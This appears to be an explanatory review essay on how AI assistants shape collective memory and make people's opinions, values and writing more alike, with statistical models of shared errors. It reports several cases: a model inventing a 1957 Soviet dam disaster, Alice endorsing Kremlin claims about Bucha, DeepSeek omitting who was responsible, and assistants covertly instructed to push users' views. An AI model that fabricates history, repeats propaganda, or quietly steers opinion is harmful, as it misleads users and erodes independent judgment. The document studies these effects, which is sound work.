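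Social media posts and museum labels had the highest failure rates, and fact checks and history textbooks had some of the lowest. A short post has less room for facts, and a model may use gentler words in a commemorative text. People who ask for different kinds of text about one event may therefore learn different things about it.

When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked for the distorted version, 81% to 97% of answers followed it. This could keep a population divided, because supporters and critics of a government could each get the history they asked for. The figure is harder to interpret as a measure of reliability, because a student preparing for a debate may have good reason to ask for the other side's case.

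The study has some important weaknesses. No historian helped to choose the events or write the two accounts. Human raters checked only 30 answers, and they often disagreed. The models were small or medium-sized, so the best current assistants may fail less often.

In one example, a model invented an event. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, and the authorities hid the disaster. The researchers asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. A model wrote about a dam that burst on August 24, 1957, sweeping away villages and killing hundreds of people. No such disaster appears in the account it was supposed to match. The model's users will share a false belief only if it keeps inventing the same accident, rather than a different one each time.

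Assistants seem to make more errors about less famous events. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard in three languages. Even in the best combination of assistant and language, only about half the answers fully matched what historians have established. Answers about the Holocaust in general tended to be more accurate than those about particular episodes, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv.

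The assistants' answers about the massacre at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, were usually accurate. German forces and their helpers killed about 33,000 Jews there in September 1941. ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, which includes the right number, but a reader who remembers only the upper end will think the death toll was nearly twice as high as it was. The researchers collected these answers in September 2023 and asked each question only once per assistant and language, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

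### Bucha

Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, while they occupied it in early 2022. The Kremlin has repeatedly spread the false claim that Ukraine staged the massacre (Euronews, 2026). Two audits include AI assistants' answers about the massacre.

Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, describes a test in which his organisation, Policy Genome, asked six assistants seven questions each about Russia's war against Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reproduces a full answer from DeepSeek, the Chinese assistant. The table's additional details about Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, come from Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI*.

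| Assistant and question | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| Alice, asked in Russian about the massacre | Ukraine staged it |
| Alice, in a screen recording | Russian forces were responsible; seconds later, a refusal replaced this answer |
| DeepSeek, asked about events in Bucha | Civilian casualties came to light after Russian troops left, and international bodies are investigating; China supports peace and dialogue |
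| DeepSeek, asked whether Russia committed crimes there | It cannot answer |

DeepSeek's longer answer has four paragraphs and conveys that something terrible happened in Bucha, but it never identifies the killers. One paragraph presents China's position as a wish for peace, though the question did not mention China. The Estonian service found DeepSeek more neutral about older events, such as Estonia's return to independence in 1991.

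Yet Samokhodskyi rated all of DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian as accurate. The two audits may have used different wording or different versions of DeepSeek, and the Estonian service doesn't give the language of its Bucha questions. In Russian, Samokhodskyi found that two of DeepSeek's seven answers (29%) used the Kremlin's terms, including "special military operation" for the invasion. With so few questions, one different answer would change a score by 14 percentage points. The Estonian service is also an intelligence agency that warns the public about China, so it isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese product.

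The four Western assistants in the test, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. Their main fault was false balance, as when one answered that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. People who use Alice in Russian and people who use ChatGPT in English could therefore form opposite beliefs about Bucha, while beliefs within each group grow more alike.

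The recording of Alice is good evidence that a filter withheld an answer the model had already produced. It doesn't show who ordered the filter or why. In a July 2026 comparison by Russia Matters, a Harvard project, Alice again gave no answer when asked who was responsible for keeping the war going. DeepSeek named both Russia and Ukraine.

Omissions that suit a government can also come from the model itself. DeepSeek's R1 usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (2025) records that R1 skipped this step when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and refused to answer. R1 also skipped the step when asked about Taiwan's independence movement, and gave the Chinese government's position. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek was asked whether Taiwan belongs to China, it suggested talking about maths, coding and logic instead.

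Models from outside China and Russia make such omissions too. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official UN languages to ask 14 models about political figures. They found some refusals or selective omissions everywhere, mostly on matters sensitive to the audience in the provider's own country. An omission is harder for users to notice than a refusal, which at least alerts them that they may have to look elsewhere.

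### Does AI change what memory is?

Memory scholars disagree about how much of this is new. Hoskins (2024), in *AI and memory*, argues that generative AI changes both what memory is and what it does. Normally, people experience an event, store some of it and later recall it. A model produces its account from patterns in data, so it can describe a past that nobody experienced or stored. People can also talk to this past, for example through a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. Hoskins calls the resulting mixture of human and machine remembering a "third way of memory". He thinks it can help people overcome forgetting but also threatens their control over what they remember and forget.

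The invented dam disaster is a good example of a past that never existed, but governments and storytellers were inventing pasts long before computers. Readers who believe the disaster happened will remember it as they would a false story from a book. Hoskins's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how societies produce accounts of the past than as one about how individual memory works.

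Other scholars object that accounts like this give the software too much power and its users too little. They point out that people have always used tools to remember, and that a chatbot's effect on memory depends on who uses it and for what. A historian of the Soviet Union would probably doubt the story about the dam, while a schoolchild might copy it into an essay. Makhortykh and colleagues list uses as different as teaching, activists' memory projects and deliberate distortion for political or commercial gain, and consider the long-term effects on remembrance unclear.

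Audits can measure things like how often Popov appears, which Wikipedia articles an answer resembles and when an assistant refuses to answer. They cannot settle whether AI has changed what memory is, because that depends partly on how one defines memory. Guey and colleagues measured which inventors the models named. They interpret the pattern as a form of "banal nationalism", the everyday reminders of nationhood that people barely notice, but call this "one interpretation consistent with the evidence, not a demonstrated mechanism". Yasseri's prediction that assistants will standardize collective memory and Samokhodskyi's description of Alice as a weapon are also interpretations.

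## Are people's beliefs, values and writing becoming more alike?

Only studies of people can show what users take from an assistant's answers, because audits record just what the assistant displays. Researchers have run such studies on opinions, values, ideas and writing style. Most measure how much people changed on average, and fewer measure how much people still differed from one another afterwards. The best evidence of convergence is about writing, which is less closely related to belief than the other three.

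### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for society and the other group's to argue that it is bad.

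Compared with people who wrote alone, participants with the favourable assistant were twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Few simply accepted whatever the assistant offered. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

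Their opinions shifted less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effects were small in both directions, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

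This shift made people hardly any more alike. Those who wrote alone were almost evenly split between yes, no and undecided, so two of them picked at random would agree about 33% of the time. Two people from the group with the favourable assistant would agree about 35% of the time, assuming those who didn't answer yes were evenly split between no and undecided.

Several of the same researchers later tested five more issues in two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, people wrote about standardized tests in education. Those whose writing tool favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without the tool. The views of people who read the tool's arguments as a list before writing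 moved less.

About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions also differed from those of people who wrote alone. This comparison would normally be unreliable, because people put themselves in this group by rejecting the suggestions. But people who reject suggestions probably disagree with them more than average, as they did in the 2023 experiment, so the true effect on them may be larger than the measured difference.

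The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured how far participants moved from opinions they had recorded weeks earlier. People with the biased tool moved toward its position, while the views of people without it did not change. Warning some participants about the bias in advance did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it immediately afterwards. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

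As in the experiments on planted false memories, the researchers built the bias into the assistant. The results show that a biased assistant can shift its users' views, but they don't show how biased ordinary assistants are or whether they all lean the same way. If two popular assistants leaned in opposite directions, they would push their users' views apart.

The experiments also measured only short-term effects, and some other effects of chatbots last longer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chatbot conversations meant to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral ones had none. The paper also cites work in which long conversations with a language model lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. When only a minority believes a conspiracy theory,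 talking some of them out of it makes the population's beliefs more alike and more accurate.

### A push in one direction or a pull toward one point

Mor Naaman, who worked on all three experiments, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. The average shifts in these experiments cannot show whether it did, because there are two ways to produce them:

push: new opinion = old opinion + c

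pull: new opinion = old opinion + k × (assistant's position − old opinion)

A push moves everyone by the same amount, c. A pull moves everyone the same fraction, k, of the way to the assistant's position, which shrinks the spread by that fraction. Suppose that opinions average 3 on the five-point scale and the assistant argues for 5. A push of half a point raises the average to 3.5 and leaves the spread unchanged, except that people already close to 5 can't move the full half point. A pull of one quarter also raises the average to 3.5, but it moves someone at 1 to 2 and leaves someone at 5 where they are, so the spread falls by 25%.

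Williams-Ceci and her colleagues could probably tell the two apart with the data from their second experiment. If the tool pulled people toward its position, those who started furthest away should have moved the most. The researchers would have to compare them with people who wrote alone, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

Shifting people's opinions can matter a great deal without making them more alike. Naaman pointed out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an American election. If support for a candidate rises from 49% to 51%, the winner changes, but the chance that two voters agree stays at about 50%.

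These experiments leave out the discussions people have with each other after consulting an assistant. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated such discussions, with language models playing both the assistant and the people. The simulated people had made-up profiles and exchanged views on 50 controversial statements over seven rounds. Some groups consisted of very similar characters and others were mixed.

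An assistant instructed to stay neutral changed the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar characters, and by 0.07 points in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider attribute the difference to the assistant restraining like-minded characters, who otherwise drive each other toward extreme views. If real groups behaved this way, a neutral assistant could make separate communities more alike by moderating the views in each. But the changes are very small, and the measure records their size but not their direction. Language models also tend to give less varied answers than people do, so they may be poor stand-ins for people in a study of variety. The researchers present the results as hypotheses to test on people.

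### Values that shifted together

Rahman and colleagues tested assistants that were supposed to take no side. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner in the city they prefer. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how similar each one was to them. The researchers used these ratings to compare how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

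Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers had instructed the assistants to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it.

All three assistants' users shifted toward personal values by more than the readers did:

| Assistant | Extra shift toward personal values, in points | In standard deviations |
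|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These effects are moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.51 standard deviations means a randomly chosen ChatGPT user would score higher than a randomly chosen reader about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no shift. Most of the change came from values such as achievement, while people's ratings of their concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences between users and readers had almost disappeared.

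Rahman and colleagues suspect that the assistants all lean toward the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, but they didn't test this explanation. The people who talked to an assistant also spent almost four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers, so some of the shift may come from the extra time.

To test for convergence, the researchers calculated how far each person's values lay from their group's average. Right after the conversations, these distances had not reliably shrunk in any of the three groups. When the researchers pooled the groups and looked only at which values people ranked above others, users had become slightly more varied than readers (p = 0.037), but with so many comparisons in one study, that could easily be chance. The assistants moved the average, but there is no sign that they also brought people's priorities closer together.

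By the end of the session, after the third dilemma, the distances between people's scores had fallen by 8% to 22% in the three groups of users and risen by 12% among the readers. Users had become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but not detectably in which values they favoured. For example, suppose one person puts achievement far ahead of tradition and another does the reverse. If both preferences become milder, their scores will be closer, but they will still disagree. About half of the difference between users and readers came from the readers growing more varied, which is hard to attribute to the conversations.

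A study of this size can easily miss convergence, because measuring a change in spread takes more people than measuring a change in an average. With 50 people in each group, this study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.33 in the average distance, or about a quarter of its starting value. Detecting a change half that size would take about 800 participants, because precision grows with the square root of the number of people. A real narrowing of 10% would probably have gone unnoticed. Each person also had only one conversation, and a small change from one conversation could build up over hundreds.

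People who get similar answers from an assistant can still write different advice. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, one assistant's replies to different people about the same dilemma had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the people's own messages. Participants then reused words and ideas from their conversations in their advice, and they drew more on their own conversation than on another person's conversation with the same assistant about the same dilemma. Yet the users' advice did not become detectably more alike than the readers' advice.

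This comparison has a weakness, because all readers given the same dilemma read the same AI-written text. If the text and the conversations both made people's advice more alike, comparing the two groups would not reveal it. The researchers could check this with their existing data. They varied the order of the dilemmas, so for each one, some people wrote their advice before seeing any AI text.

### Better stories, less variety

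The evidence on creative work is more consistent. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some people could get ideas from GPT-4 before writing a short story. According to Tech Brew (2024), the participants were not professional writers, and the ideas improved their stories, especially those of people who were less creative on their own. But *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), a study of creativity in language models, notes that the stories written with GPT-4 were more similar to each other.

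An AI assistant can improve individual stories while making them more alike. Suppose a hundred people have to write about a lost dog, and most have only a dull idea. An assistant suggests to nearly all of them that the dog leads its owner to an estranged brother. Each story may be better than the one its author would have written alone, but a reader of all hundred will find them repetitive.

Later reviews found the same trade-off. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found that people who worked with AI produced slightly more creative work but a smaller range of ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) looked specifically at similarity in 19 studies comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked alone. It found that work made with AI was slightly more alike, and this did not seem to result from journals favouring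 positive findings. A shorter version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a piece made with AI would resemble the other work in its group more than a piece made without AI would resemble the work in its own group.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the loss of variety was greatest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few of the studies that compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common also found a small loss of variety.

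De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that AI can "lead people to think alike", but most of the studies measured only the ideas people submitted, and someone who submits an assistant's idea may have thought of others. The best evidence about thinking comes from a few studies in which people who had worked with AI then did a new task without it. Their ideas were still more alike, though the researchers call this result preliminary because it rests on so few studies. In the experiment on values, by contrast, the shift had disappeared by the next task, perhaps because people carry an idea into a new task more easily than a passing change in priorities.

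### Style in 880,000 texts

The largest study of writing appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. An early version, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 880,000 texts. One part followed Reddit stories, articles from the local news site Patch and summaries of computer science papers from 2018 onward. The researchers scored the complexity of the writing in each text and calculated how much the scores varied each month. They also used software to estimate the share of texts written by AI.

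Variety fell after the release of ChatGPT in all three sources. It dropped immediately in Patch's local news. On Reddit and in the computer science papers, there was no detectable drop at the release, but variety declined gradually afterwards. In the papers, it had already been declining before ChatGPT existed, and the decline then became faster. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, mentions a sharp drop when ChatGPT came out, but not that only the local news showed it.

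The researchers then tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped to predict how varied the writing would be. It did for the computer science papers and for Reddit, but not for Patch, so AI may not have caused the sudden drop there. Few journalists can have changed how they write in the month ChatGPT came out, and a change in the site's practices could have had the same effect. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the researchers used the previous 20 months to predict each month, which meant estimating about 40 quantities from roughly 60 months of data.

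Even where AI is responsible, these figures don't show that people write more alike without its help. The monthly samples include texts that AI wrote or polished, and a growing share of such texts would reduce variety even if everyone else wrote as before. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, thinks people who don't use AI are changing too. He told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that they imitate the style of language models because it sounds influential.

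Axios also describes a Max Planck Institute for Human Development study of more than 740,000 hours of recordings, which found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had become more common in speech. This is better evidence that people have picked up something from AI, but people can use these words more often without their vocabulary becoming less varied.

A controlled test in the study by Sourati and colleagues gives clearer evidence about cause. They had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 paper summaries from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. Since the originals were the same, only the polishing can explain the difference. Polishing also made it harder to infer authors' personal traits, such as personality or political leanings, from their writing.

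The rewritten texts appeared to keep their meaning. The researchers converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and 87% of the rewritten versions scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. But a text can score highly and still lose details. In one of the study's examples, a narrator struggles against leather bindings that hold wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. A model's shortened version keeps the struggle but mentions only straps on a chair, so its readers can't remember the leather or the wood.

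*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, however, examined argumentative essays, among other texts, and found that language models changed the meaning more than human editors did, even when asked only to correct the grammar. Some of the edits altered an essay's conclusion. A model may have more opportunity to do this in an argument than in a story. People who ask an assistant to tidy their writing could therefore end up publishing more similar opinions as well as more similar prose, although this result alone doesn't show that the altered conclusions resembled each other.

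Polishing can also make writing from different cultures more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes research in which AI suggestions moved culturally distinct writing toward styles that the underlying model represents more strongly. Rahman and colleagues describe the same research as showing a pull toward Western conventions unless users ask for something else. This is a clearer case of homogenization than the shift in values, because two groups converge if only one of them moves and it moves toward the other.

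### Does uniform writing lead to uniform thought?

In a review, Sourati and colleagues argue that language models are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. They say that training makes the models favour common patterns, and that the hundreds of millions of people who use the same few models absorb some of their wording, viewpoints and ways of solving problems.

People raised similar fears about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. Sourati and colleagues think language models differ from books, schools and search engines, which supply material that people still have to work through and adapt. Two students who read the same textbook may understand and use it differently. A language model can do the reasoning and writing for both of them, which leaves less room for those differences.

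In an early version of the review, Sourati and colleagues point out that the ideas and memories that come to mind depend on cues from a person's surroundings. A smell, a street or a friend's remark will remind one person of something it would not bring up for another. When an assistant offers millions of people the same suggestion, it gives them all the same cue. If it suggests that someone writing a wedding speech include a story about how the couple met, the person is likely to search for that memory. Another speaker given the same suggestion will search for the same kind of memory, though the two stories will still be different.

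The evidence for the thesis is fairly strong for language but weaker for perspective and reasoning. The experiments on opinions show that a biased assistant can shift people's views, but they report averages, which don't show whether those views became more alike. For reasoning, the review's main example is a technique that gets language models to work through problems in explicit steps. Sourati and colleagues say only that its spread may discourage more intuitive ways of thinking. Testing this would require experiments on how people solve problems by themselves after months of using an assistant.

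They also accept that some uniformity is useful. Too much variety makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. A standard language can protect people who would otherwise face prejudice because of their dialect, and writing that reveals less about its author is better for privacy.

One objection to the thesis is that people whose letters sound alike can still disagree. Consistent with this, style became much more uniform in the controlled test while most of the meaning remained, and people in the values experiment took words from their assistants without detectably converging on the same priorities. But the experiments on opinionated assistants found that changing what people write can also change what they think, perhaps because people infer their own opinions partly from what they have written.

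AI can also increase variety. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), with more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Participants saw example ideas before they came up with their own, and their ideas became examples for later participants. In some groups, many of the examples came from ChatGPT instead of earlier participants. Those groups produced a more diverse set of ideas, although the individual ideas were no more creative.

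This result need not contradict the review by de Rooij and Biskjaer, because the studies it covered compared people who used AI with people who worked alone, who can each start from different ideas. The participants in Ashkinaze's experiment always saw other people's ideas, so they already had some shared influence, and ChatGPT's examples may have added ideas that the group lacked. An assistant may similarly add variety in a community where everyone reads the same newspaper, and reduce it where people would otherwise have relied on their own knowledge.

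Finally, people can resist becoming more alike. Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* reports that some researchers have identified writers who keep a distinctive human style, possibly because they value authenticity more than efficiency. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Such habits could preserve variety, particularly if readers come to look down on prose that sounds like an assistant. But if people all avoid the same words and sentence patterns, they may arrive at another common style. Writers who remove AI-sounding words from an article may also still have taken its facts from an assistant.

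## Why can one shared error do more harm than many separate ones?

Suppose 1,000 people in a town look up a medical question every day, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If they all use different sources, about 50 people get bad advice each day. If they all ask one assistant the same question and get the same answer, all 1,000 get bad advice on one day in 20, on average, and nobody does on the other days. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a clinic with room for 100 extra patients a day can cope with 50 and not with 1,000. On the bad day, people also have no neighbour with a different answer to make them doubt their own.

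### Why separate mistakes cancel

When people guess the size of a crowd, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is usually closer to the truth than most of the guesses. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, notes that combining opinions also lets people who know different things correct each other's biases. Both benefits shrink when people get their information from the same source.

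In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that when people answer a question with two possible answers independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. Suppose that 101 people each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a local bridge opened before 1900. About 30 will be wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least 51 are, which happens less than once in 10,000 times.

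Now suppose that some of the 101 ask an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and accept its answer.

| People who follow the assistant | Average accuracy of one person | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 75% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 80% | 95.1% |
| 61 | 85% | 95% |
| 101 | 95% | 95% |

When 61 people follow the assistant, the average person is much better informed than before, but the majority is wrong whenever the assistant is. When only 40 follow it, the other 61 could in theory outvote a mistaken assistant, but they would need 51 right answers and usually have about 43.

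Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a general limit. Each person follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. In a very large group, the majority remains reliable even when the leader is wrong, provided that

π < Δ / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is how much more likely an unaided person is to choose the right answer than a wrong one. For the bridge, Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the limit is about 29%. An assistant can therefore decide what the majority believes long before most people use it.

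People rarely vote on factual questions, but they do something similar when they ask around to check something they have heard. The example exaggerates the harm a shared error would do in that situation, because it assumes that everyone who doesn't use the assistant judges independently.

### How many separate opinions a crowd contains

Statisticians can estimate how much independence a group has left. Let r be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Then a group of N people counts as

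effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent people. The average of the group's opinions is only as precise as the average of that many independent ones. If a million people's errors correlate at 0.1, the effective number is 1,000,000 / 100,000.9, or about ten. Adding another million people hardly changes it, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

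Human errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If that range holds for the public, a million people were equivalent to only three to ten independent people before AI assistants existed. An assistant that raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 would reduce the effective number from ten to three, which is a real loss but much smaller than a drop from a million to three.

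A little shared influence is enough to produce correlations of this size. According to Karge, if an opinion leader is exactly as accurate as the people who follow it, the correlation between two people's answers equals π², where π is the probability that each person follows the leader. If each person follows the leader three times in ten, the correlation is 0.09, and no crowd can count as more than 11 independent people. The formula also assumes that every pair is equally correlated, so it would need adjusting for a population in which half the people use one assistant and half use another that gives different answers.

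When people rely on the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose five friends, each right 70% of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If they judged independently, there is about a 98.6% chance that they are right. If they all took the answer from one source that is right 70% of the time, the chance is only 70%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that unanimity looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. They cite experiments in which people often treated related pieces of evidence as independent.

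Some disagreement is normal even among good independent advisers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the majority in about 61% of cases. So when many people give the same answer to a hard question, they may all have asked the same source.

A shared error can also spread to people who would otherwise have had no opinion. In an informal vote, someone who repeats the assistant's mistake instead of saying "I don't know" adds a vote for the wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, the advice also lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11 points when something was. Those figures depend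 on how often the advice was wrong, so they don't apply to ordinary assistants.

### When people see the AI's answer and each other's

On social media, people can often see what earlier users thought of a news story, and some platforms add an AI's verdict on whether the story is true. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard economic model to this situation. In the model, users judge a story one after another. Each has a private impression that is right with probability q, and sees the same AI verdict, which is right with probability a. Each also sees earlier users' judgments, but not their private impressions.

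In the model, users weigh evidence by its odds. If q is 0.7, one impression is worth odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. If a is 0.9, the AI's verdict is worth 9 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so researchers compare their weights with logarithms:

ln 9 / ln 2.33 = 2.20 / 0.85 ≈ 2.6

One AI verdict therefore outweighs two private impressions, but not three.

Suppose the AI wrongly labels a true story false. The first user thinks the story is true, but dividing 9 by 2.33 still gives odds of almost 4 to 1 that it is false, so she calls it false. The second user realizes that she would have called it false whatever she privately thought. He therefore learns nothing from her judgment and follows the AI for the same reason she did, as does everyone after him. This happens whenever a ≥ q, that is, when the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression. The users will then be right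 exactly as often as the AI, however many of them there are, and their private impressions never become public.

A weaker AI gives people a chance to correct it. If a is 0.6, the odds that its verdict is right are only 1.5 to 1, so the first user goes with her own impression, and her choice reveals it to later users. If she agrees with the AI, their combined evidence outweighs any one later impression, and everyone after her follows the AI. If she disagrees, the second user also goes with his own impression. If he disagrees with the AI too, everyone after him rejects its verdict. If he agrees with it, his judgment cancels the first user's and the process starts again.

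| With q = 0.7 | AI more accurate than one person | AI less accurate than one person |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ends up right when the AI is right | 100% | 89% |
| Crowd ends up right when the AI is wrong | 0% | 62% |

A crowd that follows a strong AI keeps the AI's correct verdicts but cannot correct its mistakes. Following it can still be the better choice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a crowd that follows it is also right 90% of the time, while a crowd that treats it as only weak evidence is right about 86% of the time. The two approaches do equally well when the AI is right 84.5% of the time. If spreading a falsehood does three times as much harm as missing a truth, that figure rises to about 94% under Lu and colleagues' formula.

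In practice, the crowd's accuracy depends on how accurate people *think* the AI is. In a simulation with q at 0.7, the AI was right only 55% of the time. The crowd was right about 77% of the time when users gave the AI little weight, but only 55% of the time when they believed it was more accurate than they were.

Someone who reads the comments afterward can be badly misled. When ten users agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1 if each judged independently, but only 9 to 1 if they all simply followed the AI.

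The model fits a labelled news feed better than it fits ChatGPT, because people usually consult an assistant alone. But its first step, in which a person gives up her own impression because the AI's evidence is stronger, can happen with either.

### How people actually weigh the AI

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 groups of 11 people judged whether news items were real. Participants took turns and saw the earlier judgments in their group. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Perfectly rational users who knew these figures would have followed the AI at once, because its verdict provided as much evidence as about 18 first impressions.

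The average user did not give the AI's verdict enough weight to follow it regardless of her own view. When the verdict came after she had formed an impression, she gave it about half the weight of that impression, and as much weight as three or four earlier users' judgments. When the verdict came first, it counted as much as about six earlier judgments. About 20% of people gave the AI enough weight to follow it regardless of their own view, 46% gave their own impression clearly more weight, and the rest fit neither pattern.

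A wrong AI verdict still made groups less accurate. Their consensus was right well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups without AI. These results are more informative than the simulations because they measure human judgments, but they don't cover what people remembered later.

The experiment is a poor guide to how much a crowd loses by following an AI. Its news items were so hard that people's own impressions were little better than guesses, so those who stuck with them were mostly rejecting a better source. Repeating the experiment with items that people judge correctly 70% of the time would be more useful.

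### When a common source is better

Most people look things up for their own use, not to contribute to a majority. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together will act on the answer, so what matters to her is how often it is right. In the bridge example, the average number of people with a wrong answer falls from 30 to 15 when 61 of the group follow the assistant, and it would fall to five if everyone did. A shared source that is much more accurate than those it replaces can easily be worth an occasional shared mistake, unless that mistake does far more harm than many scattered ones.

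An AI can even make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first of two experiments, an AI marked the suspicious spot and estimated the chance of cancer during training, during the later diagnoses, both or neither. The researchers then combined the diagnoses of three people at a time by majority vote.

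| When the AI was available | One person's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Only in training | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Only while diagnosing | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, the majority diagnosis was right about five percentage points less often than it would have been if people's errors were independent, probably because novices find the same scans difficult. The gap was only about two points when people could consult the AI while diagnosing, even though they all saw the same predictions. People corrected many of the AI's mistakes. They disagreed with it in about two thirds of the cases where it was wrong, and in less than a quarter of those where it was right.

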